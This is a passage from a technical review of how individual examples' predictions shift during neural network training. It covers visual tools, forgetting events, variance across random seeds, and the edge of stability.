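- Two maples went from green to autumn colours. One had been mislabelled as an oak and now came out as a maple. The network was already right about the other, and its probability for maple rose slightly, from 14.62% to 15.67%.
- Five oaks received autumn colours. Two became maples, and the probability for maple rose for the other three.

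The test used only ten pictures, but every change went in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and a general sensitivity to edited pictures would not explain that. Nobody has run a comparable test on the antique cars.

Some confusion comes more from the labels than from the network. The network often mixed up man, woman, boy, girl and baby, so the researchers asked 31 people to label the same pictures. People made fewer errors than the network, but they also confused boys, girls and babies with one another. When they saw a picture a second time, they gave it a different label 17% of the time. If a network's prediction for such a picture keeps switching between boy and girl, more training may not help, because the picture doesn't show clearly which label is right.

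### Maps of training

Labels change abruptly even when the network's internal values drift slowly. A flow diagram shows when an image's predicted label changes from car to truck, but not whether the image had been close to the border between the two classes for ten epochs. *DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a map. In the paper's classifier, the layer before the final scores describes each image with 512 numbers. A second network compresses these to two, which give the image's position on the map. It also learns to turn any position back into 512 numbers, so the tool can colour the background by the class that the classifier would predict there. White borders mark the places where the two highest-scoring classes are nearly tied.

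Such maps are hard to compare over time. *NeuroMapper* (2022) explains that maps drawn independently for each epoch may differ in scale or rotation, or be mirror images, even if the classifier has barely changed. An image could then seem to move across the map for no reason. NeuroMapper, which displays 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, aligns the maps so that an image has similar positions at neighbouring epochs. DeepVisualInsight starts each map from the previous one and penalises changes to the mapping, most heavily when images keep the same neighbours.

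Yang and colleagues followed a single test picture of a cat through adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to fool it. Over three rounds, the network's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 68.8% on altered images but fell from 92.3% to 89.9% on ordinary test images. On the map, the ten altered images nearest to the cat, all labeled "dog", moved into the region for dogs. The cat moved with them, ending up on the wrong side of the border. The map shows one of the images behind the drop in accuracy on ordinary images.

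In another case, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and then trained on the full set. Correctly labelled images moved into the territory of their label within the first few epochs. Mislabelled images stayed in their original territory until late in training, then moved to that of their false label. Training accuracy rose from 60.42% at epoch 10 to 88.44% at epoch 200, so part of the late improvement was the network memorising errors. Because the researchers had chosen the mislabelled images themselves, they knew why those images behaved differently, whereas Pühringer and colleagues had to guess about the antique cars.

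A two-dimensional map must still distort movement in 512 dimensions, and Yang and colleagues measured how much. An image should move far on the map if its nearest neighbours in the network's own representation have changed a lot, and little if they haven't. A perfect match would give a correlation of −1 between the stability of an image's neighbours and the distance it moves. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the correlation was −0.498, against −0.448 for the best-known alternative method. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in movement, so a path on the map can suggest which images to examine, but their actual probabilities still have to be checked. The same group (Yang, Lin and colleagues) later presented TimeVis in *Temporality Spatialization*, which aims to make the paths more faithful by also linking each image to itself at neighbouring epochs.

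### Single prompts in language models

The closest recent counterpart to InstanceFlow's traces follows language models instead of image classifiers. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a web page where users can move a slider through a model's saved checkpoints and see its most likely next token at each one. The page also shows what each layer would predict if it were the last, a technique known as the logit lens. The researchers acknowledge that predictions from the middle layers can be unreliable guides to how a model works, but at the last layer the lens gives the model's actual output.

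Their main example is Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million weights, and the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the most likely continuation at training step 8,000. It then lost first place for most of the time between steps 12,000 and 56,000, with its probability falling to 3.0% at one point, and was back in first place at the final step, 143,000. It led at only 10 of 38 checkpoints. Some of the other 28 came before the model had learned the fact, so 28 overstates how often the answer was lost.

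The model ranked "oxygen" first for the prompt "Water is made of hydrogen and" at step 8,000, but not at the end of training. A developer who tested only the final checkpoint would conclude that the model never learned the answer. A larger model, with 160 million weights, also lost a correct answer. At step 32,000 it completed a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", but by the end it ranked "Paris" third.

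The word "learned" needs some caution here, because "Tokyo" ranked first at the final step with a probability of just 8.2%. When many tokens have such low probabilities, a small change in the weights can reorder them. The models are also tiny by the standards of 2026, and the examples come from 16 prompts that the researchers chose. They show that answers can come and go during language-model training, but not how common this is.

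Okada and colleagues also found that the measurement can add changes that didn't come from training. To make the checkpoints small enough to download, they tried compressing the weights to 8 bits each. For the last checkpoint of Pythia-70M, the compressed model's top prediction matched the original's in only 52% of cases with one version of the method and 71% with another. The mismatch was smaller at early checkpoints, so a user would have seen a trend over training that came partly from the compression. They settled on storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 bits, which left every top prediction in their test unchanged.

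### Evidence from users

Most of the evidence that these displays help people comes from their developers. The labelling case for ConfusionFlow involved working researchers, who found the tool easy to use and wanted to follow up their findings by looking at single images. The antique-car case had no outside participants, and Yang and colleagues tested the accuracy of their maps but not what users learned from them.

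Little has changed since. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) use a flow diagram much like InstanceFlow's, but its columns are the layers of a trained network instead of epochs. With it they found airplanes that the network labelled as birds, perhaps because a vapour trail resembled a neck or a leg. They call for further tests of such explanations and leave a user study to future work. *NeuroViz* (2026) reports a user study that compared seven tools for visualising neural networks. Participants found training more transparent with NeuroViz, and their mental workload did not increase. But NeuroViz animates the signals and weight updates inside a network, not its changing predictions on single images, and the study measured usability, workload and trust. Neither paper tests whether people who follow single images find the real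 causes of errors more often than people who watch accuracy curves. Testing that would require errors with known causes, such as deliberately mislabelled images.

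## Are the changes random, or do they belong to particular examples?

The InstanceFlow example with the antique cars comes from a single training run. If predictions for the same cars change to "truck" in every run, the cause is in the images, and it makes sense to ask what is unusual about them. If different cars switch each time, the changes are probably random rather than caused by the difference between old and modern cars.

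Researchers test this by repeating the training with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training images. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, found that predictions for the same training images went from right to wrong in run after run. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that whether a fully trained network gets a difficult test image right is close to random. These findings are compatible, though they seem to point in opposite directions, and smaller studies from 2026 have reproduced parts of both.

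### Counting forgetting events

A forgetting event is a change from right to wrong between successive checks on a training example. Checking after every weight update would be ideal, but it would mean classifying all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images each time. Toneva and colleagues instead used the predictions that the training program makes anyway. Before updating the weights on each batch, the program recorded whether the network classified each image in the batch correctly. If the network had classified an image correctly at its previous appearance but now got it wrong, the program added one to that image's count.

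An image comes up about once per epoch, so the count misses any case where the network forgets an image and relearns it before the next check. Turnover between two checkpoints has the same limitation. If the network classifies an image correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next, it must have forgotten the image in between. The count is therefore a lower bound on the true number of forgetting events, as long as the image is identical at each check.

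Toneva and colleagues called an image unforgettable if the network classified it correctly at some point in training and never misclassified it afterward. Harder datasets had a smaller share of these images. On MNIST, 91.7% of the training digits were unforgettable in all five runs. The share fell to 75.3% when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. It was 31.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.6% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each.

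The forgetting counts were also repeatable. Across ten CIFAR-10 runs, the average correlation between the counts from two runs was 0.892, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the runs were split into two groups of five and the counts added up within each group, the correlation between the two groups' totals was 0.976.

The second figure sounds like stronger evidence, but it follows from the first. Suppose each count is the sum of a stable part, which belongs to the image, and noise that differs from run to run. If single runs correlate at $r$, a formula from the theory of mental testing gives the correlation between sums over $m$ runs:

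$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.892$ and $m = 5$, the result is 0.976, the same value Toneva and colleagues observed. The counts are consistent with each image having a fixed tendency to be forgotten, with noise making up about 11% of the variation in a single run.

### Changing the labels

A correlation between runs shows that forgetting depends on the example, but not which feature of the example matters. Toneva and colleagues tested the effect of labels by giving a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images new ones. The most forgotten images were then the ones with changed labels, and none of those was unforgettable. The same pictures had far fewer forgetting events when they kept their original labels, so the labels must have made the difference. Adding heavy random pixel noise to 20% of the pictures, without changing their labels, had a similar effect.

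CIFAR-100 contains a natural version of this experiment. Its 36 most forgotten images all appeared in the training set more than once, under different labels. One picture was labelled both "girl" and "baby". Whichever label the network predicts for such a picture, it is wrong about one of the copies, and training on one copy pulls the prediction away from the other's label.

### How much forgetting would happen by chance?

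Toneva and colleagues also estimated how much switching random variation alone would cause. They made a copy of the network with the same starting weights. At each step they calculated the gradient for the real network, shuffled its numbers and applied the result to the copy, so the copy's weights moved by realistic amounts but in random directions. Averaged over five runs, each image had at most two forgetting events in the copy, and most had less than one.

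This control is weaker than it looks. A network that takes meaningless steps learns little, so it has few right answers to lose. Its predictions also can't have changed much. A program that guessed among ten classes at each of 200 epochs would go from right to wrong about 18 times per image (199 steps, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9). The control rules out aimless drift in the weights as the source of the forgetting counts. It doesn't measure the more interesting kind of chance, which is how often a *trained* network would switch its prediction on images where two classes are nearly tied.

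The CIFAR-10 counts have another problem. The network trained with data augmentation, which alters each picture slightly every time it comes up, and with cutout, which blanks out a randomly placed square. The counting method takes its predictions from the training batches, so they were almost certainly predictions for altered pictures. If the square covers a cat's head at epoch 11 but not at epoch 10, the network may get the cat right and then wrong without any change in its weights. The count would then be too high, and no longer a lower bound. The MNIST counts may have a similar problem, since that network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

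The main finding holds despite these alterations. If the network can recognise an image only by one small detail, the square will repeatedly cover that detail in every run, so the count would still be a property of the image. The alterations also can't explain why changing a label raises the count. But the 31.3% is probably too low for unaltered images, and part of the 0.892 may reflect how sensitive each image is to cropping.

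Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, avoided the problem by running the whole training set through the network after every epoch, without altering the pictures and with the random parts of training switched off. They studied fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one large dataset continues training on a smaller one. They fine-tuned a convolutional network and a transformer to classify retina scans and, separately, photographs of 200 bird species. They trained each combination of network and dataset ten times on the same images with different seeds. The rank correlation of forgetting counts between runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.56.

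That confirms that forgetting is partly repeatable, but the agreement is much weaker than 0.892. The altered pictures, the shorter training (17 to 50 epochs instead of 200) and the head start from earlier learning may each explain some of the gap. More than half of the images were never forgotten once learned, which leaves few forgetting events to rank the images by. Logging the same CIFAR-10 runs on both altered and unaltered pictures would show how much the alterations matter.

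### Sixty thousand runs

Jordan looked at the test images that networks get wrong after training. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs, 60,000 times, changing only the seed. He did the same with 16 epochs, 4 epochs and no training. The 64-epoch networks had an average accuracy of 94.42%, and the best was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

Training many times and keeping the best network gained almost nothing on new images when Jordan tested it by dividing the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Lucky seeds had gained their extra points on the particular images in the first half.

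A network's errors on different images are almost independent. The network classified test image 776 correctly in 36.2% of the 64-epoch runs and image 796 in 60.7%. If these results were independent, it would classify both correctly in 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of runs. The actual rate was 21.8%. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five where the actual and expected rates differed by more than two percentage points.

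If all errors are independent, the error rates of the single images also determine how much accuracy varies between runs. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. The variance of the accuracy on $n$ images is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145%, and Jordan observed 0.149%. We can estimate how much the networks truly differ in quality by subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance. This gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2}$, or about 0.03%. The fully trained networks were almost equally good, although they made different mistakes.

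Two networks both classify image 776 correctly with probability 0.362² = 13.1% and both get it wrong with probability 0.638² = 40.7%. In the remaining 46.2% of cases, one is right and the other is wrong, which is close to the 50% expected if each result were a fair coin flip. A developer who trains twice and sees image 776 go from wrong to right has therefore learned almost nothing about the second network.

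The outcome also can't be traced to any particular random choice. In another experiment, Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 before training and left everything else the same. Training magnified this tiny difference until, after 128 epochs, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, nearly the same as the 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

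### A repeatable rate and a random outcome

Independent errors need not be equally likely on every image, and in Jordan's figures the error rates differ enormously from image to image. The formula uses a separate rate, $\varepsilon_i$, for each image. To see how much this matters, we can calculate the turnover between two runs, $\frac{2}{n}\sum \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, under three assumptions about where the average network's 558 errors fall.

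| Where the errors fall | Turnover between two runs | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On the same 558 images in every run | 0% | 0% |
| On each image at its own measured rate | 4.2% | 0.145% |
| On all 10,000 images with equal probability | 10.5% | 0.23% |

The middle row is what Jordan's predicted standard deviation implies. If every image were equally likely to be misclassified, two networks would differ on more than 1,000 of the 10,000 images, but they differ on about 420. So the errors are concentrated on certain images, though not the same ones every time. The result for image 776 in any one run is luck, but its rate of 36.2% is stable under that training method, and another 60,000 runs would give almost the same figure.

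The same reasoning explains how forgetting counts can be repeatable even if the switches are random. If a network got one image right with a probability of 99% at every epoch and another with a probability of 70%, each time independently, the first would have about two forgetting events over 200 epochs and the second about 42. Each image's count would be similar in every run, so the counts would correlate strongly between runs. Real epochs are not independent, since each starts from the weights of the previous one, but the example shows that a high correlation between counts doesn't require predictable switches.

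Jordan connects the large number of images with intermediate rates to a property called class-wise calibration, which Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. Among images that 30% to 40% of separately trained networks label as cats, for example, about 30% to 40% really are cats. For the share of networks choosing a label to match how often that label is right, the networks must disagree with one another on ambiguous images. Jiang and colleagues showed that when this property holds, the expected churn between two networks equals their average error rate. The CIFAR-10 runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues come close to this, with a churn of 7.96% and an error rate of 8.34%.

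If the network learned a feature in some runs but not others that made it mistake antique cars for trucks, errors on antique cars would rise and fall together, and pairs of such cars would show up in Jordan's search. He found hardly any pairs of this kind, although weak dependence of less than two points could still exist. If the same holds for InstanceFlow's simpler network, antique cars may be harder than modern ones in every run, while which of them it mistakes for trucks varies by chance from run to run.

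### When whole runs differ

Jordan's result holds for fully trained networks tested on images like those they trained on. After only 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56%, while the formula predicted 0.22%. Networks that did well on one half of the test images then tended to do well on the other half, so some runs were truly better than others. This matters when following predictions through training, because most checkpoints come from unfinished networks. However, Jordan lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run, whatever its length, so a 4-epoch run differs somewhat from a long run at its fourth epoch.

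Too high a learning rate also made whole runs differ, as did unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. He estimated that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger one. So it makes sense to train the larger version several times and keep the best network.

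The last exception is a test set that differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their true accuracy varied by about 0.03 points on similar photographs, but by 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech recognition models trained with different random seeds had word error rates within 0.04 points of one another on recordings like the training data, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection, Common Voice.

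Results can also depend on what researchers measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input won't change a network's label. Results from ten seeds differed by up to 83 points. The correlation between the seeds' scores on different test sets was 96.3% in one comparison and 45.5% in another, compared with 3.1% for ordinary accuracy in Jordan's work. Some seeds' advantages carried over to new data, but how much depended on the dataset.

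### How well do a few runs rank the examples?

If each example has a stable tendency, a few training runs might be enough to measure it and rank the whole dataset by it. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, examined how reliable such rankings are. They trained a network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and gave every training image several difficulty scores, including average loss, average accuracy over training and forgetting count.

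The scores mostly measured the same thing. One shared component accounted for about 85% of the variation among them, which supports the idea that some images are harder than others. The rankings of individual images were much less reliable. When the scores were averaged over two separate sets of five runs, the typical image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 between the two rankings, depending on the score. When the images were divided into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of them switched halves. Most scores also varied more between runs for hard images, which are usually the ones people want to find.

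This is consistent with the correlation of 0.976 that Toneva and colleagues found between groups of five runs. If scores follow a bell curve with that correlation, the typical image's rank still shifts by roughly 4% of the dataset. We can therefore say that the top tenth of a ranking is more forgettable than the bottom tenth, but not that the image ranked 12,000th is more forgettable than the one ranked 13,000th.

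The difficulty ranking also depends partly on the kind of network and how it was trained. On the retina scans, Daga and Ramu gave each image a fragility score based on its record of right and wrong answers. The scores from two runs correlated at 0.45 when both used the convolutional network, 0.59 when both used the transformer, and 0.30 when the runs used different networks. Kwok and colleagues could tell two kinds of network apart from the difficulty scores of only eight well-chosen images.

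### Changes within a run and differences between runs

Toneva and colleagues followed training images from epoch to epoch within a run, while Jordan compared test images at the end of separate runs, so neither study can replace the other. The made-up records below show three images over the last five epochs of two runs, with R for right and W for wrong.

| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Forgetting events in each run | Do the finished networks differ? |
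|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | RRRRR | WWWWW | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| Ship | RWRWR | WRRWR | 2 and 1 | No |
| Deer | RWRWR | RWRRW | 2 and 2 | Yes |

The predicted label for the frog stays the same within each run, but it differs between the two networks. Predictions for the ship keep switching, though both networks happen to end on the right answer. Someone who compared only the finished networks would think the frog was unstable and the ship was not.

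Both situations probably occur in practice. Jordan's learning rate fell to zero, so the weights had almost stopped moving by the end of each run, and many of the images on which his networks disagreed may have been as steady as the frog. Daga and Ramu's records contain many images like the ship. For images forgotten at least once, the network had a 2% to 5% chance per epoch of losing a correct answer and a 47% to 70% chance per epoch of recovering a lost one, so most lapses ended within an epoch or two.

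Recording only whether a prediction is right or wrong also loses detail in either comparison. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, 100 times for each source of randomness, and compared each network with the average of the others. Some networks with similar accuracy and churn differed noticeably in how many images they were unsure about. Recording the gap between the two highest class scores at each epoch, as well as the label, would distinguish near-ties from large changes.

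### Checks that separate pattern from noise

A study of single predictions first needs several training runs with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, uses retraining with a new seed as its control, because this shows how much results change when the developer changes nothing else. In that study, the variation between training runs was about twice the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. On CIFAR-10, it was the smaller of the two, so developers can't rely on a figure from someone else's experiment.

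*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports three runs of fine-tuning a model on the same 2,000 items. The runs made 39, 39 and 41 errors on 1,000 test items. All three missed the same 27 items, and only one or two runs missed another 26. If errors fell on items at random, the three runs would almost never share even one. So about half of the items that at least one run missed were hard in every run, while errors on the others depended on the seed.

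Runs can be compared only if their records refer to the same images. In an earlier version of their study, Daga and Ramu let the seed change which images were in the training set, then matched the records by position, so the tenth image in one run was usually a different picture from the tenth in another. The correlations were between 0.002 and 0.137, and Daga and Ramu concluded that forgetting was not repeatable. Matching the same records by file name gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53. The first results did not look wrong, but Daga and Ramu point out that comparing a run with itself would have exposed such an error, since the correlation should be exactly 1.

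Overlaps need a chance baseline as well. Daga and Ramu took the most fragile tenth of the retina scans according to each of their two networks and divided the number of scans in both groups by the number in either. The result was 0.294, which is low on a scale from 0 to 1 but more than five times the 0.053 expected from two random tenths. For forgetting counts, a useful baseline shuffles the order of each image's right and wrong answers while keeping the number of each. An image that is right at 100 of 200 epochs would have about 50 forgetting events if the order were random, but at most one if its right answers formed a single block. Comparing the real count with both figures shows whether the prediction kept switching between right and wrong or changed once and stayed.

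That comparison needs many checkpoints, because with only two, a lasting change and a brief lapse look the same. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Toneva and colleagues, the ranking of images by forgetting count was reasonably close to final after 25 epochs and very stable after 75. When Daga and Ramu cut all their retina runs to 17 epochs, the agreement between runs of the convolutional network fell from 0.45 to 0.39.

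Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Image classifiers lack this source of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that it needs to be treated separately from noise due to the training seed, because random word choices affect each question independently, whereas a seed can affect many questions together.

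In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how easily random changes can be mistaken for changes that belong to particular examples. Other researchers had reported that certain mathematics problems were "unlearnable" for a language model, meaning that the model occasionally solved them but hardly improved at them during training. Finding such problems starts with selecting the hard ones, defined here as those the model solves at most 10% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, a problem counts as hard only if the model fails every time, since even one success gives a rate of 12.5%. A problem with a true success rate of exactly 10% has a 43% chance of eight failures (0.9⁸), so it would be missed more than half the time.

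Chakma and colleagues identified the hard problems twice, using 32 attempts per problem each time. The two sets had an overlap of 0.751 when they came from models from separate training runs, and only 0.798 when they came from the same checkpoint. Random word choices alone therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as was seen between training runs. They estimated that reaching an overlap of 0.80 would take about 40 attempts per problem, and reaching 0.90 about 242.

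Although the membership of the supposedly unlearnable group was not repeatable, its slow learning was. As a group, these problems improved in all five training runs, at about a third of the rate of the problems labelled learnable.

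## What makes individual predictions oscillate while the average loss falls?

Some examples switch between right and wrong more often than others, in run after run. This doesn't explain why a network starts misclassifying examples it had classified correctly, since every step of gradient descent moves in a direction that should lower the loss.

But the loss it should lower is the *average* loss. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $L$ for the average over all examples. If the step is small, the loss on example $i$ changes by about

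$$\Delta \ell_i \approx -\eta \, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla L$$

In a gradient descent step, the loss on an example falls if its gradient points roughly the same way as the average gradient, and rises if it points roughly the opposite way. To first order, the average change in loss is $-\eta \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L$ is the average gradient, so it can't be positive. For example, if a network has a single weight and three examples have gradients of −2, −2 and 1, the average gradient is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the three losses by about −0.2, −0.2 and +0.1, so the average falls by about 0.1 even though the loss on the third example rises.

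This accounts for a single rise. For a prediction to oscillate, its loss has to go up and down repeatedly.

### Opposing signals

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, traced such oscillations to strong features that help one group of images and hurt another. Their simplest example is blue sky. An untrained network cannot tell a bird from a plane, but a bright blue background strongly affects its outputs, and most CIFAR-10 images with that background show planes. If the network treats sky as evidence for "airplane", its loss falls on planes with sky and rises on everything else with sky. The two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, hence the name opposing signals.

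At first the network settles on a compromise, where the pull from the plane images cancels the pull from the other sky images. Training then strengthens the connections that carry useful information through the layers, so the same small change in the weights has a growing effect on the outputs for sky images. The compromise is like the floor of a valley whose walls get steeper.

Eventually the walls are too steep for the size of the steps. Let $w$ be the distance from the valley floor, measured along the direction that strengthens or weakens the link between sky and "airplane", and let $\lambda$ be the curvature of the loss in that direction. One step of gradient descent changes the distance to

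$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so each step overshoots the valley floor but lands a little closer to it than the last. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, so each overshoot is 10% larger than the last, and after ten steps the distance has grown 2.6-fold. The overshoots grow when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2. Because each overshoot puts the weights on the opposite side of the valley, the loss is high on planes with sky after one step and on other images with sky after the next.

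The swings grow until the losses on these few images are large enough to make the average loss spike. Then either the network relies less on sky, which flattens the valley, or the weights jump to a different valley. Full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set, often stays close to the limit for much of training. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed this in 2021 and named it the edge of stability. Rosenfeld and Risteski later proposed a reason for it.

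### Finding the groups

To find the groups, Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every training image at every step. They took the images whose loss rose or fell the most at a given step and sorted them by eye. One pair of groups was planes with sky and other objects with sky. Another was cars and trucks with prominent wheels and headlights. They plotted twenty images per group, a number they call arbitrary. The losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions, and large swings coincided with spikes in the overall loss.

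Choosing the images with the largest changes guarantees large changes, but it doesn't guarantee that the images will look alike or that their losses will keep moving in opposite directions afterwards, which are the findings that matter. Sorting the images into groups by eye is harder to defend. Rosenfeld and Risteski say of the groups "I know it when I see it", and published unsorted images from three kinds of network and several seeds so that readers could judge for themselves. Which groups appeared, and in what order, varied between networks.

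They also decided against a formal definition, because it is often unclear whether a picture contains a feature, and there is no obvious threshold for how much of the feature makes the picture an outlier. The groups also change during training, and depend on what the network responds to as well as the data. When the researchers trained a small network to fit a smooth mathematical curve at evenly spaced points, the data had no outliers in the usual sense, yet the losses on neighbouring stretches of the curve still alternated. The groups are easier to identify in text. After a colon, for example, the next token may be a line break or the word "the", and when a small language model's loss on one kind of passage rose, its loss on the other fell.

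Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this explanation without relying on visual judgment by passing a plain block of sky blue through the ResNet-18 during training. If the explanation is right, the network's response to the block should first grow, then alternate between classes, and slowly weaken as the network learns better features. They saw this sequence, with the probability of "airplane" rising and falling from step to step.

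Developers rarely use full-batch descent, and instead use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch. Rosenfeld and Risteski therefore trained a second image network, VGG-11, in batches of 128. The losses of the paired groups still moved in opposite directions, though not at every step, which makes sense if a batch often contains more images from one group than from the other. Small groups have noisier averages, so they also plotted a random group of the same size for comparison, and its loss varied much less.

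### Why the average barely moves

Suppose that in one step the loss rises by 5 on each of 20 images and falls by 3 on each of 20 others, in a training set of 50,000. The average changes by

$$\frac{20 \times 5 - 20 \times 3}{50{,}000} = 0.0008$$

If the loss on each of the other 49,960 images falls by 0.001, the average loss falls by 0.0002, and the curve shows slight progress.

After the step, the network gets all of the first 20 images wrong. A rise of 5 in the loss divides the probability of the right class by about 148. That probability was at most 1 before, so it is now below 0.7%. With ten classes, the most likely class always has a probability of at least 10%, so it can't be the right one.

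Most changes in loss are far smaller. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the loss rose on about half of all training images at any given step, in both full-batch and stochastic training. They suggest that many ordinary images contain traces of the features that are strong in the outliers. A tiny rise in loss changes the predicted label only if two classes were nearly tied. The researchers recorded losses, not label switches, so we can't tell from their figures how many forgetting events opposing signals cause. But the swings could explain why a network keeps forgetting and relearning the same images, and why those images are often atypical.

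### Changing the learning rate in the middle of a run

The match between group losses and spikes fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Rosenfeld and Risteski went further by training VGG-11 with a learning rate so small that the steps never overshot. The network's response to blocks of sky and other colours then kept growing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the response was similar until the oscillation began and then slowly shrank. The oscillation therefore seems to help by discouraging the network from relying on crude features.

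Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, ran a tighter experiment. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and followed four groups of 50:

- typical images, close to the average picture of their class
- boundary images, whose nearest neighbours were an even mix of cars and trucks
- distant images, which the researchers made by taking typical images and pushing them away from the average of the other class
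- mislabelled images, which were typical pictures with the wrong label

One experiment split the training run in two when the curvature reached the limit of $2/\eta$. One copy kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability, while the other continued at half the rate, which doubled the limit to $4/\eta$ and stopped the overshooting. The copies were compared at equal values of learning rate times steps, so the slower one was not at a disadvantage.

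The loss on distant and mislabelled images fell faster in the copy that stayed at the edge, while the loss on typical and boundary images fell faster in the copy with the lower learning rate. The copies started from identical weights and differed only in learning rate, so that must have caused the difference. The effect was temporary, because the curvature in the slower copy kept rising until it reached the new limit.

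Two controls help to explain which images benefit. The distant images had all moved along the same line, from the average truck to the average car or the reverse. When Kwag and colleagues moved them equally far in random directions, most of the advantage disappeared. To benefit, an image therefore has to belong to a group that pushes the weights in the same direction, and being unusual isn't enough. The second control replaced the main experiment's squared error with cross-entropy. With squared error, an image keeps contributing to the gradient even after the network has classified it confidently. With cross-entropy that contribution fades, and only the mislabelled images still benefited from staying at the edge.

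The researchers had built the distant images artificially, so they also looked at the unaltered training images. They measured the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and how closely its gradient lined up with the direction of the overshooting. There was almost no relation before the edge of stability (−0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 at the edge. The antique cars in the InstanceFlow example may be distant images of this kind, although distance here is between raw pixel values, which is a poor measure of how a car looks.

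This is good causal evidence that overshooting changes which examples a network learns. It comes from five seeds, and the pattern also appeared with other networks, optimisers and pairs of classes. However, it weakened as the number of classes grew, and the main experiments used full-batch descent on small networks. Kwag and colleagues measured the average loss of each group, not switches in individual predictions, and their experiment doesn't show what causes the overshooting. To test whether opposing groups cause it, one could remove one group of a pair, such as all non-plane images with a blue sky, and check whether the losses on the other group stop swinging.

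### Sudden drops inside a smooth curve

Opposing signals produce movement that largely cancels out. A smooth average can also hide lasting improvements, as it did for the tokens Wang and colleagues studied, whose losses dropped abruptly at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that the loss on a single token may also be an average that hides such improvements. For example, predicting one digit of a sum can require both adding two digits and carrying a 1, and a model may learn the two skills at different times.

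Their method, POLCA, splits the change in each token's loss by direction in weight space. A training step moves the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. If $b$ is one direction out of a set at right angles to one another, the part of the change in token $x$'s loss that belongs to $b$ is approximately

$$\bigl(b \cdot \nabla \ell_x(\theta_t)\bigr)\,\bigl(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\bigr)$$

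The first factor is how fast the token's loss changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 in one direction and 0.2 in another, and the token's loss has slopes of −3 and +1 in those directions. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.2, but the token's ordinary loss curve would show only their sum, −0.1. The full method adds a correction for curvature.

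There are millions of possible directions, so Kangaslahti and colleagues pick a few dozen. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding those already chosen. They add up each token's contributions over time, which gives one curve per token and direction, and then cluster the tokens by the shape of their curves.

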